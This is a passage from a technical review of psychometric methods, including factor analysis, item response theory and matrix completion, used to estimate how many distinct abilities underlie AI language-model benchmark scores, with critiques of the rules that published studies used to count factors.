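Epoch AI used principal components instead of a factor model. Its scores are the ones behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. The analysis had five steps:

1. Keep only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, and only models with at least eight scores.
2. Where a model has been tested with several reasoning settings, treat them as one model and take its best score on each benchmark.
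3. Convert the scores to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
4. Fill each empty cell with a weighted average from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight.
5. Compute the principal components and compare their sizes with those from random data of the same shape.

The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. The second is borderline in the parallel analysis, and the rest are no larger than noise would produce. The table lists, in alphabetical order, the benchmarks that make up about 80% of each component's squared weights. A dash means the benchmark isn't among the main ones for that component.

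| Benchmark | Weight on the first component | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Aider polyglot | 0.29 | – |
| Balrog | 0.27 | – |
| CadEval | 0.24 | – |
| Factorio Learning Environment | – | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.25 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.30 | – |
| GSO-Bench | 0.22 | – |
| LiveBench | 0.27 | – |
| OSUniverse | – | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | – | 0.35 |
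| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.28 | – |
| SimpleBench | 0.27 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.23 | – |
| The Agent Company | – | 0.42 |
| VideoMME | – | −0.35 |
| VPCT | – | −0.28 |
| WeirdML | 0.26 | – |

The first component weights science, mathematics, programming and games fairly evenly, as one would expect of a general factor. On the second component, the four large positive weights are on agentic benchmarks, in which a model must carry out a task in many steps, for example by operating a computer. The negative weights are on two vision tests and one advanced mathematics test.

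The five highest-scoring models on the second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. The component could therefore be described just as well as a difference between two developers. It seems separate from general capability, since GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are next to each other at the bottom. Epoch AI considers the component believable despite its borderline size because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

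The first component explains only half the variance in this table, so parallel analysis was less likely to miss a second one here than in the tables where the first explains three quarters. But filling in the empty cells may have made the second component look stronger than it is. A filled-in score is an average over similar models, so it has less independent noise than a real score and follows the pattern those models share. Unless the random tables had the same share of cells emptied and filled in the same way, the threshold for keeping a component would be too low. One could check this by deleting the same cells from each random table and imputing them with the same method.

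### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues ran their own tests instead of using a leaderboard. They gave 44 tasks to 60 models from 24 families and averaged each score over three versions of the prompt. The models picked from fixed answers in 25 of the tasks. In the other 19 they wrote free text, which another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded.

They chose eight factors using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

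Neither part of the rule is reliable. In a table of 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. The risk is smaller in real data, where strong factors leave less variance for noise, but parallel analysis would still have required an eigenvalue of about 1.9 for the eighth component, instead of 1. The 85% requirement doesn't distinguish shared from unique variance. In the ten invented benchmarks, the first two components account for 83.2% of the variance, so the rule would add a third, which contains only unique variance.

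The eight factors differ greatly in strength. Nine tasks have loadings of at least 0.78 on the factor for general language understanding, and eight have loadings of at least 0.79 on the one for long documents. But the highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, which means it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. The factor for truthful, instruction-following text depends largely on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scores 5.2 standard deviations above average and accounts for nearly half of the factor's variance.

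Maimon and colleagues tested how stable their eight-factor solution was. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. When they extracted six or seven factors instead, some of the eight merged or disappeared. When they extracted nine or ten, the eight remained recognisable and the extra ones were redundant. These results suggest that the eight-factor solution is stable, although a stable solution can still contain more factors than necessary.

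Their reliability check is less informative. They report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a group of tests ranks the test-takers, of 0.84 for the tasks that define a factor. Four tasks reach that value if their average correlation is 0.56, which is also the average among all 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' table. Four tasks picked at random from a table with one strong general factor could therefore have an alpha just as high.

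Some of the factors may also reflect task format instead of ability. Maimon and colleagues note that tasks with fixed answers mostly load on three of the factors and free-text tasks on three others. The same model graded all the free-text answers, so if the grader preferred a certain style, that preference would raise or lower a model's scores on all 19 of those tasks together. The factor model would attribute this shared variance to the factors.

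### Comparing the counts

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule | Number found | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method and Bayesian factor analysis | 3 factors | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then tests of fit | 1 at first; finally a general factor, a group factor and 3 correlated pairs | 66% for the general factor |
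| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser rule | 1 factor | About 74% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors | At least 85% required |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later, out of 39 | Parallel analysis | 1 component and a borderline second | About 50% for the first |

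Every count of one in the table comes from parallel analysis, and the counts of three and eight come from other rules. This suggests that the choice of rule explains much of the disagreement. An example supports this: in the data on ten benchmarks and 156 models, the first component accounts for less than 80% of the variance, so another study's requirement that the components account for 85% would give at least two components instead of one.

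Parallel analysis might have given fewer than three factors for Burnell and colleagues' table. Random data of the same size, 29 models by 27 tasks, have second and third eigenvalues of about 2.9 and 2.6. In the real data, the average correlation of 0.56 implies a first eigenvalue of at least 15.6, and the three factors together account for about 22 of the total variance of 27. That leaves at most about 7 for the second and third eigenvalues combined, so one or both could have fallen below the random values.

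A wider range of tasks also seems to leave more room for secondary factors. In the three tables with 8 to 12 benchmarks, the first component accounts for roughly 75% of the variance or a little more. In Burnell and colleagues' table, the average correlation implies only that the share is at least 58%, and in Epoch AI's wider collection the share is about half. The two ScandEval tables are a closer comparison because both have 199 models. The Kaiser rule gives one factor for the table with eight tasks and two for the table with 24, but parallel analysis gives two for both.

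The studies with the most tasks also used different rules from most of the others, so the published counts alone can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require applying several rules to the same models while varying the set of tasks.

The number of models explains less, since the count of eight comes from 60 models and the parallel analysis of 591 models gave one. As in the ten-benchmark example, extra models do little to help parallel analysis find a weak factor behind a dominant one. Kearns found five factors with 4,395 models, which fits the expectation that very large tables support higher counts, though that study also differs from these in other ways.

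Whether a study used components or factors also seems to matter little for the count, because parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule normally use component eigenvalues even when the analyst then fits a factor model. The choice matters more for interpreting the count, because components include unique variance. Epoch AI's study is the only one of the six to report components, though the two dimensions in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* also include unique variance.

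### How far to trust the counts of one

All four studies that found one factor used parallel analysis, which often misses a weaker factor when one factor dominates. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used rules with different weaknesses. Holm and colleagues also used the Kaiser rule, but it has the same weakness.

Only Ilić and Gignac tested whether one factor was enough, and they found that it was not. Their result is the strongest evidence in the six studies that parallel analysis undercounts factors on AI benchmarks. The test would be easy to repeat on the ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, where the result would be more informative about current models.

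Poor fit doesn't show that the missing factor is an important ability. With 591 AI models, even a small overlap between two tests can make a one-factor model fit badly. Some of the misfit in that study came from pairs such as the two history exams, and few people would see knowledge of European and US history as evidence of a new general ability. The one-factor results are still informative about the size of the leading factor, which accounts for most of the variance in all three smaller tables, but they are poor evidence that there are no other factors.

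### Factors that near-duplicate tasks may have created

The higher counts have the opposite weakness, because a few near-duplicate tasks can be enough to produce a factor. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor is the clearest case. Three of its four main tasks measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, one on international English, one on tweets and one on a mixed collection called The Pile. These three correlate with each other at 0.91 to 0.96. The fourth, a grammar test called BLiMP, correlates with them at 0.73 to 0.81. With only one of the three prediction tasks, the factor would have rested on that task and BLiMP. The factor isn't just an artefact, since predicting text is a real ability and models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at it. But it counts as a third broad ability partly because HELM measures text prediction several times.

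Maimon and colleagues' table has many such overlaps. Two of the tasks use questions from HotpotQA with different sets of documents, two require judging whether a pair of sentences or questions mean the same thing, and two require judging whether a review is positive. Most of these load on the two broadest factors, which would probably still appear if the overlapping tasks were removed. The entailment factor seems less likely to remain. Its highest loadings are 0.92 for QNLI and 0.89 for RTE, which both require judging whether one short text follows from or answers another, and the next highest is 0.73.

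Maimon and colleagues removed one task at a time, which can't show whether a factor arises only from near-duplicate tasks, because the removed task's near-duplicate stays in the table and preserves the factor. A better test would remove or merge whole groups of similar tasks and then choose the number of factors (k) again.

Ilić and Gignac came closest to doing this by giving three pairs of overlapping tests their own terms in the model. A factor for knowledge and reading remained, but three of its six tests are compilations of MMLU exams that correlate at 0.98 or more, so the factor may partly reflect repetition. Epoch AI's second component has a milder version of the problem. OSWorld and OSUniverse both test whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and together they account for 26% of the component's squared weight.

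### The missing test with sBIC

None of the six studies used sBIC, and none used ordinary BIC to choose the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues' Bayesian analysis is the closest to these methods, since it also compares numbers of factors by their probability.

In Holm and colleagues' table, for example, the first two factors have eigenvalues of 5.9 and 0.3. If all eight tasks had the same unique variance, it would be 0.225, and by a rough calculation the second factor would raise the log-likelihood by about 15.5 with 83 models. BIC also requires a gain of 15.5, so it could select either one factor or two. sBIC requires only 8.4 and would select at least two, whereas parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule found one.

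The eigenvalue of 0.3 is rounded. Values between 0.25 and 0.35 would give gains of about 11 to 20, a range in which the BIC result could change but the sBIC result would not. Two other problems are more serious. The tasks surely differ in their unique variances, and related models carry less information than 83 independent ones would. If the 83 models carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the gain would be about 7.5, just above the 7.1 needed under sBIC at that sample size.

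Both Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac published their full correlation matrices, so anyone could apply sBIC to them. It is better suited to Ilić and Gignac's data, which cover 591 models and 12 tests, because the theory assumes many more models than benchmarks. With that many models, BIC and sBIC would probably both select several factors, including some that only link two nearly identical exams.

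## Models that name the abilities in advance

The six exploratory studies group benchmarks by how their scores correlate. An analyst can instead first state which abilities each benchmark or question needs, and then test whether the scores fit. The number of abilities is then part of the hypothesis being tested, rather than estimated from the data.

### Confirmatory factor analysis

Confirmatory factor analysis uses the same general equation as before, covariance = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, but the analyst sets some of the loadings to zero in advance. For the ten invented benchmarks, one hypothesis is that group A needs one ability, group B needs another, and the two abilities may correlate. This sets half of the 20 loadings to zero, leaving ten loadings, ten unique variances and one correlation to estimate. That is 21 numbers, compared with 29 in the exploratory two-factor model, so more patterns in the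 data would contradict the hypothesis. The zeros also fix the rotation, because rotating the axes would make them nonzero.

In a bifactor model, every benchmark loads on a general factor and on one group factor, and none of the factors correlate. The earlier three-factor description of the ten benchmarks is a bifactor model, with loadings of 0.825 on the general factor and 0.332 on the group factors. In a second-order model, the general factor affects the benchmarks only through the group abilities. This model also reproduces the matrix exactly if each benchmark loads 0.889 on its group ability and each group ability loads 0.928 on the general factor.

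All three models fit the ten columns perfectly, so fit alone isn't enough to choose between them, and the number of factors in a confirmatory model isn't directly comparable with k.

### Models of single questions

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, works with single questions instead of benchmark scores. The data are a table of right and wrong answers with one column per question. In the multidimensional version, the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly is

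P(correct) = σ(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + … + aⱼₖθᵢₖ − bⱼ)

The θs are the model's k abilities, the a's measure how strongly the question depends on each ability, and b is its difficulty. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If the abilities exactly offset the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and if they exceed it by 2, the chance is 88%. The θs correspond to the factors in factor analysis, and the a's to the loadings. Hardy and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that factor analysis and item response theory are mathematically equivalent for right-or-wrong answers.

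The analyst can leave all the a's free or set some to zero. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) lets each question depend only on the ability for its own domain and sets the question's other a's to zero, so there are as many abilities as domains. It also estimates a general ability and uses a penalty to favour solutions in which a model's abilities are similar across domains.

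### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues compared several hypotheses on the same data. They used 4,287 entries submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025, with answers to about 20,700 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (hard school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard, IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (reasoning that combines several pieces of information). Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing, so they drew 400 small samples of questions and fitted six structures to each.

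The table shows the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), for which the paper cites traditional limits of 0.95 and 0.06. The last column shows how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

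| Structure | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 6 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 1 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 7 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated abilities, one per benchmark | 6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 7 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 7 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

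The three measures disagree. Five of the six structures are acceptable by RMSEA, but none is by CFI. The structure with six unrelated abilities fits worst but ties for the best prediction, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict the next one. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it does well on both fit and prediction. They treat the correlated version as a check on what extra flexibility can achieve, and warn that larger samples of questions would probably make it fit even better without bringing it any closer to the truth.

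They also measured how much of the fit came from flexibility by shuffling the questions between benchmarks, keeping the number in each the same, and fitting the structures again. With the shuffled groups, the bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a single factor. Nearly half of its advantage over a single factor therefore doesn't depend on grouping the questions by benchmark. For the correlated version, the share is about 86%. Some of this is flexibility, but real overlaps between questions from different benchmarks may also contribute.

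The data measure only about three of the seven factors reasonably well, which is another reason not to read the bifactor result as seven abilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated scores that reflects real differences between models. It was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the mathematics factor, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four. These values come from small samples of questions and would be higher with more questions.

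The evidence for a separate instruction-following factor is the strongest, because it doesn't rest only on how well the statistical model fits the scores. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor changes with model size and different kinds of training. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units but barely changed the IFEval factor (−0.08). The leaderboard labels models that use a chat template, which is a sign of instruction tuning. That label was associated with an increase of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a decrease of 0.22 in the general factor. Because the two factors respond so differently, they are unlikely to be the same ability.

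The general factor is strongly linked to model size, which fits Kearns's argument that a dominant factor can be a proxy for size. Kearns's statistical model includes size from the start. In it, an AI model's size helps determine its capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. This statistical model did better than an ordinary factor model on fit measures that reward simplicity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Whether an analyst finds a general factor in a table of scores can therefore depend on whether they have already accounted for size.

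### Sources of ranking noise

Hardy and colleagues also used generalizability theory, which splits the variance of scores into parts that come from different sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43% of the variance. They affect all models alike, so they don't change who ranks above whom. The remaining 57% divides as follows:

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of the remaining 57% |
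|---|---|---|
| Contributor (who submitted the model and how well they documented it) | 8.6% | 15% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 7% |
| Type of post-training or deployment | 1.9% | 3% |
| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% | 26% |
| Other combinations | 12.5% | 22% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | 26% |

Contributor matters more than architecture and deployment type combined. It also reflects real differences in training data and tuning, so it is noise only for someone comparing architectures. Combinations that involve the benchmark, such as when one contributor's models do unusually well on one benchmark, matter most for the number of factors. Secondary factors could explain some of this variance, but a single general factor could explain little of it.

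When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of the average score, the two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The general factor is therefore useful for broad comparisons but a poor way to identify the best model.

Hardy and colleagues account for near-copies among the entries when they analyze size and ranking noise, but they treat the entries as independent when they compare the six structures.

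### Four axes instead of one

A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from late summer 2026, gives each model four ability scores instead of the single score that Epoch AI calculates. It applies the equation for single questions to whole benchmark scores and allows for guessing. It also includes nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models.

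Only 6% of the cells in its data table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the developers fitted four axes without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. They then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, with similar rules for other groups, and assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the last. The table shows how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit, measured by the total log probability density of those scores relative to the final version.

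| Version | Sets of axes found | Prediction relative to the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four axes, no added assumptions | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

A four-axis model clearly predicts better than a one-axis model. It also predicts better than a three-axis model under the same assumptions, which is some evidence against three. The comparison doesn't include five or six axes, so it can't rule them out. Even in the final version, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on one axis.

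A single axis also fits the scores less well when people are included alongside AI models. Average humans score nearly 100% on VPCT, a visual test that is hard for many AI models, while skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. No single ranking can fit both results. Finding out how many axes are needed for the AI models would require repeating the comparison without the human groups.

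The developers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The fourth may reflect gaps in the table more than a separate ability. Its most typical benchmarks have scores only for models from mid-2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from the table whether this ability still varies separately from the others among current models.

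### Three factors from 858 questions

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, fitted the logistic equation to a complete table of 5,055 models and 858 questions. The questions come from Metabench, which selects informative ones from six older benchmarks. Unlike Hardy and colleagues, Huang and Gu left the loadings free, but they set the number of factors at three because the results were stable and easy to interpret across random splits of the data.

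After a varimax rotation, questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) loaded most strongly on the first factor, those from HellaSwag and WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) on the second, and those from TruthfulQA on the third. Huang and Gu call the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. Two of the three factors each correspond largely to a single benchmark, so they could also reflect question format. GSM8K, for instance, is the only one of the six benchmarks in which models write out an answer instead of choosing one.

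Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't show that three factors are better than two or four, which might have been just as stable. Huang and Gu don't report that comparison. The models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so both halves of a random split will contain versions of the same base models.

Huang and Gu also calculated how precisely the answers determine each model's rank on each factor. On every factor, the 95% intervals for the five highest-scoring models all included first place, and many intervals covered dozens or hundreds of places. Their method is cautious, since in a simulation with 2,000 models and half of the answers missing, the intervals covered 590 places on average and always contained the true ranks. Still, 858 questions are too few to determine which model is best at, for example, quantitative reasoning.

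### More answers but no more models

Single questions provide far more data than benchmark averages, but how precisely each question's loadings can be estimated still depends on how many models answered it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used about 677,000 answers from only 134 models. The 5,055 questions came from eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth.

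Their criteria gave different numbers of dimensions, and they settled on three. Two was best by BIC. The likelihood of held-out models' answers kept rising up to four, the most they tried, but the gains shrank from 14,718 for the second dimension to 6,794 for the third and 2,286 for the fourth. They also estimated one ability for each of the eight benchmarks and applied parallel analysis to those estimates, which gave two or three dimensions depending on the version.

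The BIC result depends on what counts as n. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the number of models, so log n is 4.9. If n were the number of answers, log n would be 13.4, and their published likelihoods imply that BIC would choose one dimension. The number of models is the better choice because each question's parameters are estimated from at most 134 answers. But BIC's penalty may still be too large, since surplus dimensions also make this kind of model singular. If the correct penalty for a surplus dimension were half of BIC's, as in ordinary factor analysis, the third and fourth dimensions would both be kept. That calculation is also unreliable, because the theory assumes many more models than questions.

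*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them under three conditions, on 1,040 planning questions, and compared two rules for combining abilities. Under the additive rule, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Under the product rule, the chance of success is the product of a separate probability for each ability, so a model needs all of them. Two abilities combined by the product rule did best on both AIC and BIC. Huang and colleagues interpret the two abilities as checking single actions and reasoning about which states a plan can reach.

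The BIC result depends on the sample size used in the penalty. The gap between the published AIC and BIC values implies that the penalty used n = 9, although there were 11 models. With n = 10 or more, BIC would have preferred one ability. The comparison of the two rules is also uneven, because the paper's additive version gives every ability the same weight on every question. Only the sum of the abilities then matters, so adding a second one can't improve the fit. In the usual equation, the weights differ between questions.

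Prediction loss on held-out answers gives better evidence for a second ability. With the product rule, the average loss fell from 0.357 with one ability to 0.325 with two, but only to 0.321 with three and 0.319 with four. A product-rule fit for the four-axis index did not converge.

With so many questions, parameter counting no longer limits k in practice. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) considers models with up to 256 dimensions and chooses among them by how well they predict held-out answers. The number of AI models available for fitting then sets the limit on k.

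### Rating the questions instead of the models

All of these methods, even the confirmatory ones, learn about abilities from differences between models. ADeLe, short for AI evaluation with Demand Levels, defines the abilities without using the models' answers. It has four steps:

1. Experts write a rating scale for each of 18 abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences.
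2. Annotators use the scales to rate how much of each ability every question demands.
3. Evaluators run an AI model on the questions and record how its success rate changes as each demand rises, which gives a profile of 18 ability levels.
4. They predict whether the model will succeed on a new question by comparing its profile with the question's demands.

The ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI evaluation has neither. An ability that most models have, or that most lack, doesn't show up as a factor, so a new generation of models can change the count. The team blame changing models and narrow sets of benchmarks for the conflicting published counts. The objection is correct, but the earlier comparison of published studies suggests that the choice of rule for counting factors also explains much of the disagreement.

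They also consider it inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three abilities and that their performance is uneven across tasks. They overlook unique variance. If every benchmark loads 0.86 on a single factor, about a quarter of each benchmark's variance is still unique. A model could easily score half a standard deviation above its general level on one benchmark and half a standard deviation below it on another.

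ADeLe's ratings also cast doubt on using benchmark names as labels for abilities. For nine of 14 benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT, the ADeLe Team found no overlap between the abilities the benchmark was supposed to measure and those it measured by the team's criteria. This may help explain why the benchmark labels accounted for only part of the remaining correlations in Hardy and colleagues' data.

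For 15 models, predictions from the profiles scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and between 0.73 and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks, using the same measure as in the table of six structures. The profiles therefore carry over to new tasks fairly well, but that doesn't make 18 an estimate of the number of abilities. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as evaluators then test which ones help predict performance. If the 18 levels rise and fall together across models, a factor analysis of the profiles would find far fewer than 18 factors, but 15 models are too few to check whether they do.

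## How many factors help to predict a missing score

Several of the studies above tested their models on answers left out of the fitting. An analyst can choose the number of factors, k, in the same way, by hiding some known scores, predicting them with one factor, then two, and so on, and keeping the number that gives the smallest error. This method needs no eigenvalue cut-off or penalty for extra parameters. Adding a factor always improves the fit to the visible scores, but it improves predictions of the hidden scores only if the pattern it captures also holds for them.

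### The procedure

The usual tool is matrix completion, which fills the empty cells of a table from the others. A rank-k model describes each standardised score as a sum of k products, and each product multiplies a number for the AI model by a number for the benchmark. These numbers play the part of factor values and loadings, although most versions have no separate unique variance for each benchmark. The analyst proceeds as follows:

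1. Hide a random part of the known scores.
2. Standardise each benchmark, using only the visible scores.
3. Fit a rank-one model. A common method, Soft-Impute, puts a guess in every empty cell, computes the best rank-one approximation of the whole table, replaces the guesses with its values, and repeats until they stop changing.
4. Predict the hidden scores, convert them back to the original scale and record the errors.
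5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with rank two, rank three and so on.
6. Hide a different part of the scores and start again. After several rounds, choose the rank with the lowest typical error.

### What to hide

Hiding single cells tests how well the method fills gaps in an existing table. The model's other scores stay visible, as do closely related models' scores on the same benchmark, so the method may predict well just by copying a related model's score.

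Hiding whole models is a stricter test. The analyst fits the factors without a model's row, then uses a few of that model's scores to place it on the factors and predict the rest. Related models left in the data can still improve the predictions. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, removed whole families of related models one at a time and found that predictions for them were usually less accurate.

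If the analyst hides every score on a benchmark, there is no data from which to estimate its loadings. To predict those scores, a factor model needs either outside information about what the benchmark tests or some models' scores on it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports an experiment with the second approach on 23 benchmarks. The median error for the hidden scores was 5.8 points when five models' scores on a benchmark were visible, and 4.7 points when 20 were. Kearns also ran a test on held-out tasks.

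Hiding the newest models tests whether the pattern found in older models still holds for models that may be stronger than any of those or trained differently. A random split can't test this, because the table still contains models released around the same time as each hidden one.

### Rank two in BenchPress

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, uses this approach on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The table has 2,604 scores, so 77% of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran Soft-Impute at a range of ranks, on both the original scores and their log-odds (logits). On both scales, the median percentage error was lowest at rank two and rose at higher ranks.

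They then held out the newest 17 models together and used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest. Rank two was still best on the logit scale. On the original scale, the errors at ranks one, two and three were too close to tell apart.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report the share of variance that two components explain in parts of the table with no empty cells. This share is always above 90%, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. The part with the most benchmarks (13) has only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five directions, so the top two components would explain at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were.

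BenchPress is a practical predictor chosen from combinations of seven ways of rescaling the scores and twelve prediction methods, which ranged from each benchmark's average to a small neural network. It is a rank-two model on the logit scale with a penalty on large values, and it was the best of the methods that predicted every hidden score. Some regressions had slightly smaller percentage errors but failed to predict 14% or more of the hidden scores. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for the benchmark's average. The same model on the original scale did only a little worse, with a median percentage error of 8.3% instead of 7.8%.

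The figure of two factors is less firm than it sounds, because BenchPress uses three numbers per AI model, though the paper's summary mentions only two. The third is an offset, the model's average standardised score, which BenchPress adds to the rank-two part. It acts like a general factor with equal loadings on all benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also took the rank from the Soft-Impute runs and did not tune it again for this predictor.

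They did tune the rank for two other methods, choosing from one, two, three and five. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative factor values or loadings, did best with rank one on all seven scales. Probabilistic matrix factorisation did best with three or five. Both methods were less accurate than BenchPress, but their results show that the best rank depends on the method as well as the table.

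In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 85% of the cells empty. BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points. They kept its rank at two, so the result shows that BenchPress still works, but not that two is still the best rank.

### Why the best rank can be lower than the true number

A real factor can make predictions worse if there is too little data to estimate it, as the cross-validation results of Drton and colleagues suggested. Suppose an analyst knows all the loadings for the ten invented benchmarks and wants to predict a model's hidden score on a benchmark in group A from r of the model's other scores, half from each group.

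With one factor, the prediction is the average of all r scores. This ignores the contrast between the groups, which adds 0.055 to the expected squared error. With two factors fitted by least squares, the prediction is the average of the r/2 scores from group A. This captures the contrast, but it averages half as many scores, so the noise in the average has twice the variance. The hidden benchmark's own unique variance, 0.21, adds to the error either way:

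- one factor: 0.21 + 0.055 + 0.21/r
- two factors: 0.21 + 0.42/r

| Visible scores | Error with one factor | Error with two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| 8 | 0.291 | 0.263 |

Two factors lie behind the scores in every row, but including the second improves predictions only once about four scores are visible. The analyst can also give the second factor partial weight. With two visible scores, the best weight is about a third, which reduces the error to 0.35, lower than with either model in the table. Penalties on large values and Bayesian priors also reduce the weight of factors, so the best number of factors depends on how strongly the method restrains each one. This may be one reason why the Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index predicted better with four axes than with three, even though its table was only 6% full.

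In practice, the analyst has to estimate the loadings too. Moving from rank two to rank three in the BenchPress table adds more than 200 numbers to estimate from at most 2,604 scores. A third factor improves the predictions only if it reduces their error by more than the mistakes in those estimates increase it. The higher error at rank three is therefore poor evidence that a third factor doesn't exist.

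*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) makes this trade deliberately. It uses pairwise comparisons between models to estimate how strong each one is in different categories of task. Its low-rank method keeps three dimensions, which account for about 95% of the variation in the full data. This introduces a small systematic error but greatly reduces noise.

### Why it can be higher

A drop in prediction error from rank one to rank two is better evidence of a second dimension, because fitting noise would not help to predict hidden scores. But that dimension doesn't have to be a broad ability.

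Near-duplicate benchmarks are one alternative. Suppose someone adds a second version of benchmark 1 to the invented table, and the two versions correlate at 0.95. Predicting benchmark 1 from the two broad factors leaves a squared error of at least 0.21, while predicting it from the second version alone leaves 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10, so a third dimension for this pair could improve predictions. The pair would also raise k by one, so the best rank would exceed the number of broad abilities but not k.

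The BenchPress table contains several editions of the same mathematics contests, and closely correlated benchmarks clearly help its predictions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos masked every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, the prediction errors changed significantly (p < 0.001). Masking all benchmarks from the target's category, such as mathematics, made no clear difference, so the useful benchmarks often come from other categories. There was also no clear relation between how well the rank-two pattern fitted a benchmark and how well BenchPress predicted it.

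Curved relations between benchmark scores can also add dimensions. Suppose one ability lies behind an easy benchmark and a hard one. As the ability rises in two equal steps, the easy score might go from 50% to 88% to 98%, and the hard score from 2% to 12% to 50%. The easy score rises mostly in the first step and the hard score mostly in the second, so the relation between them isn't a straight line. A rank-one model can't fully capture this pattern, so a second dimension would improve its predictions even though there is only one ability. On the logit scale, both scores rise by two units per step, and one dimension is enough. In the BenchPress data, rank two predicted best on both scales, so simple curves like this can't fully explain the second dimension.

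### Dense and sparse tables

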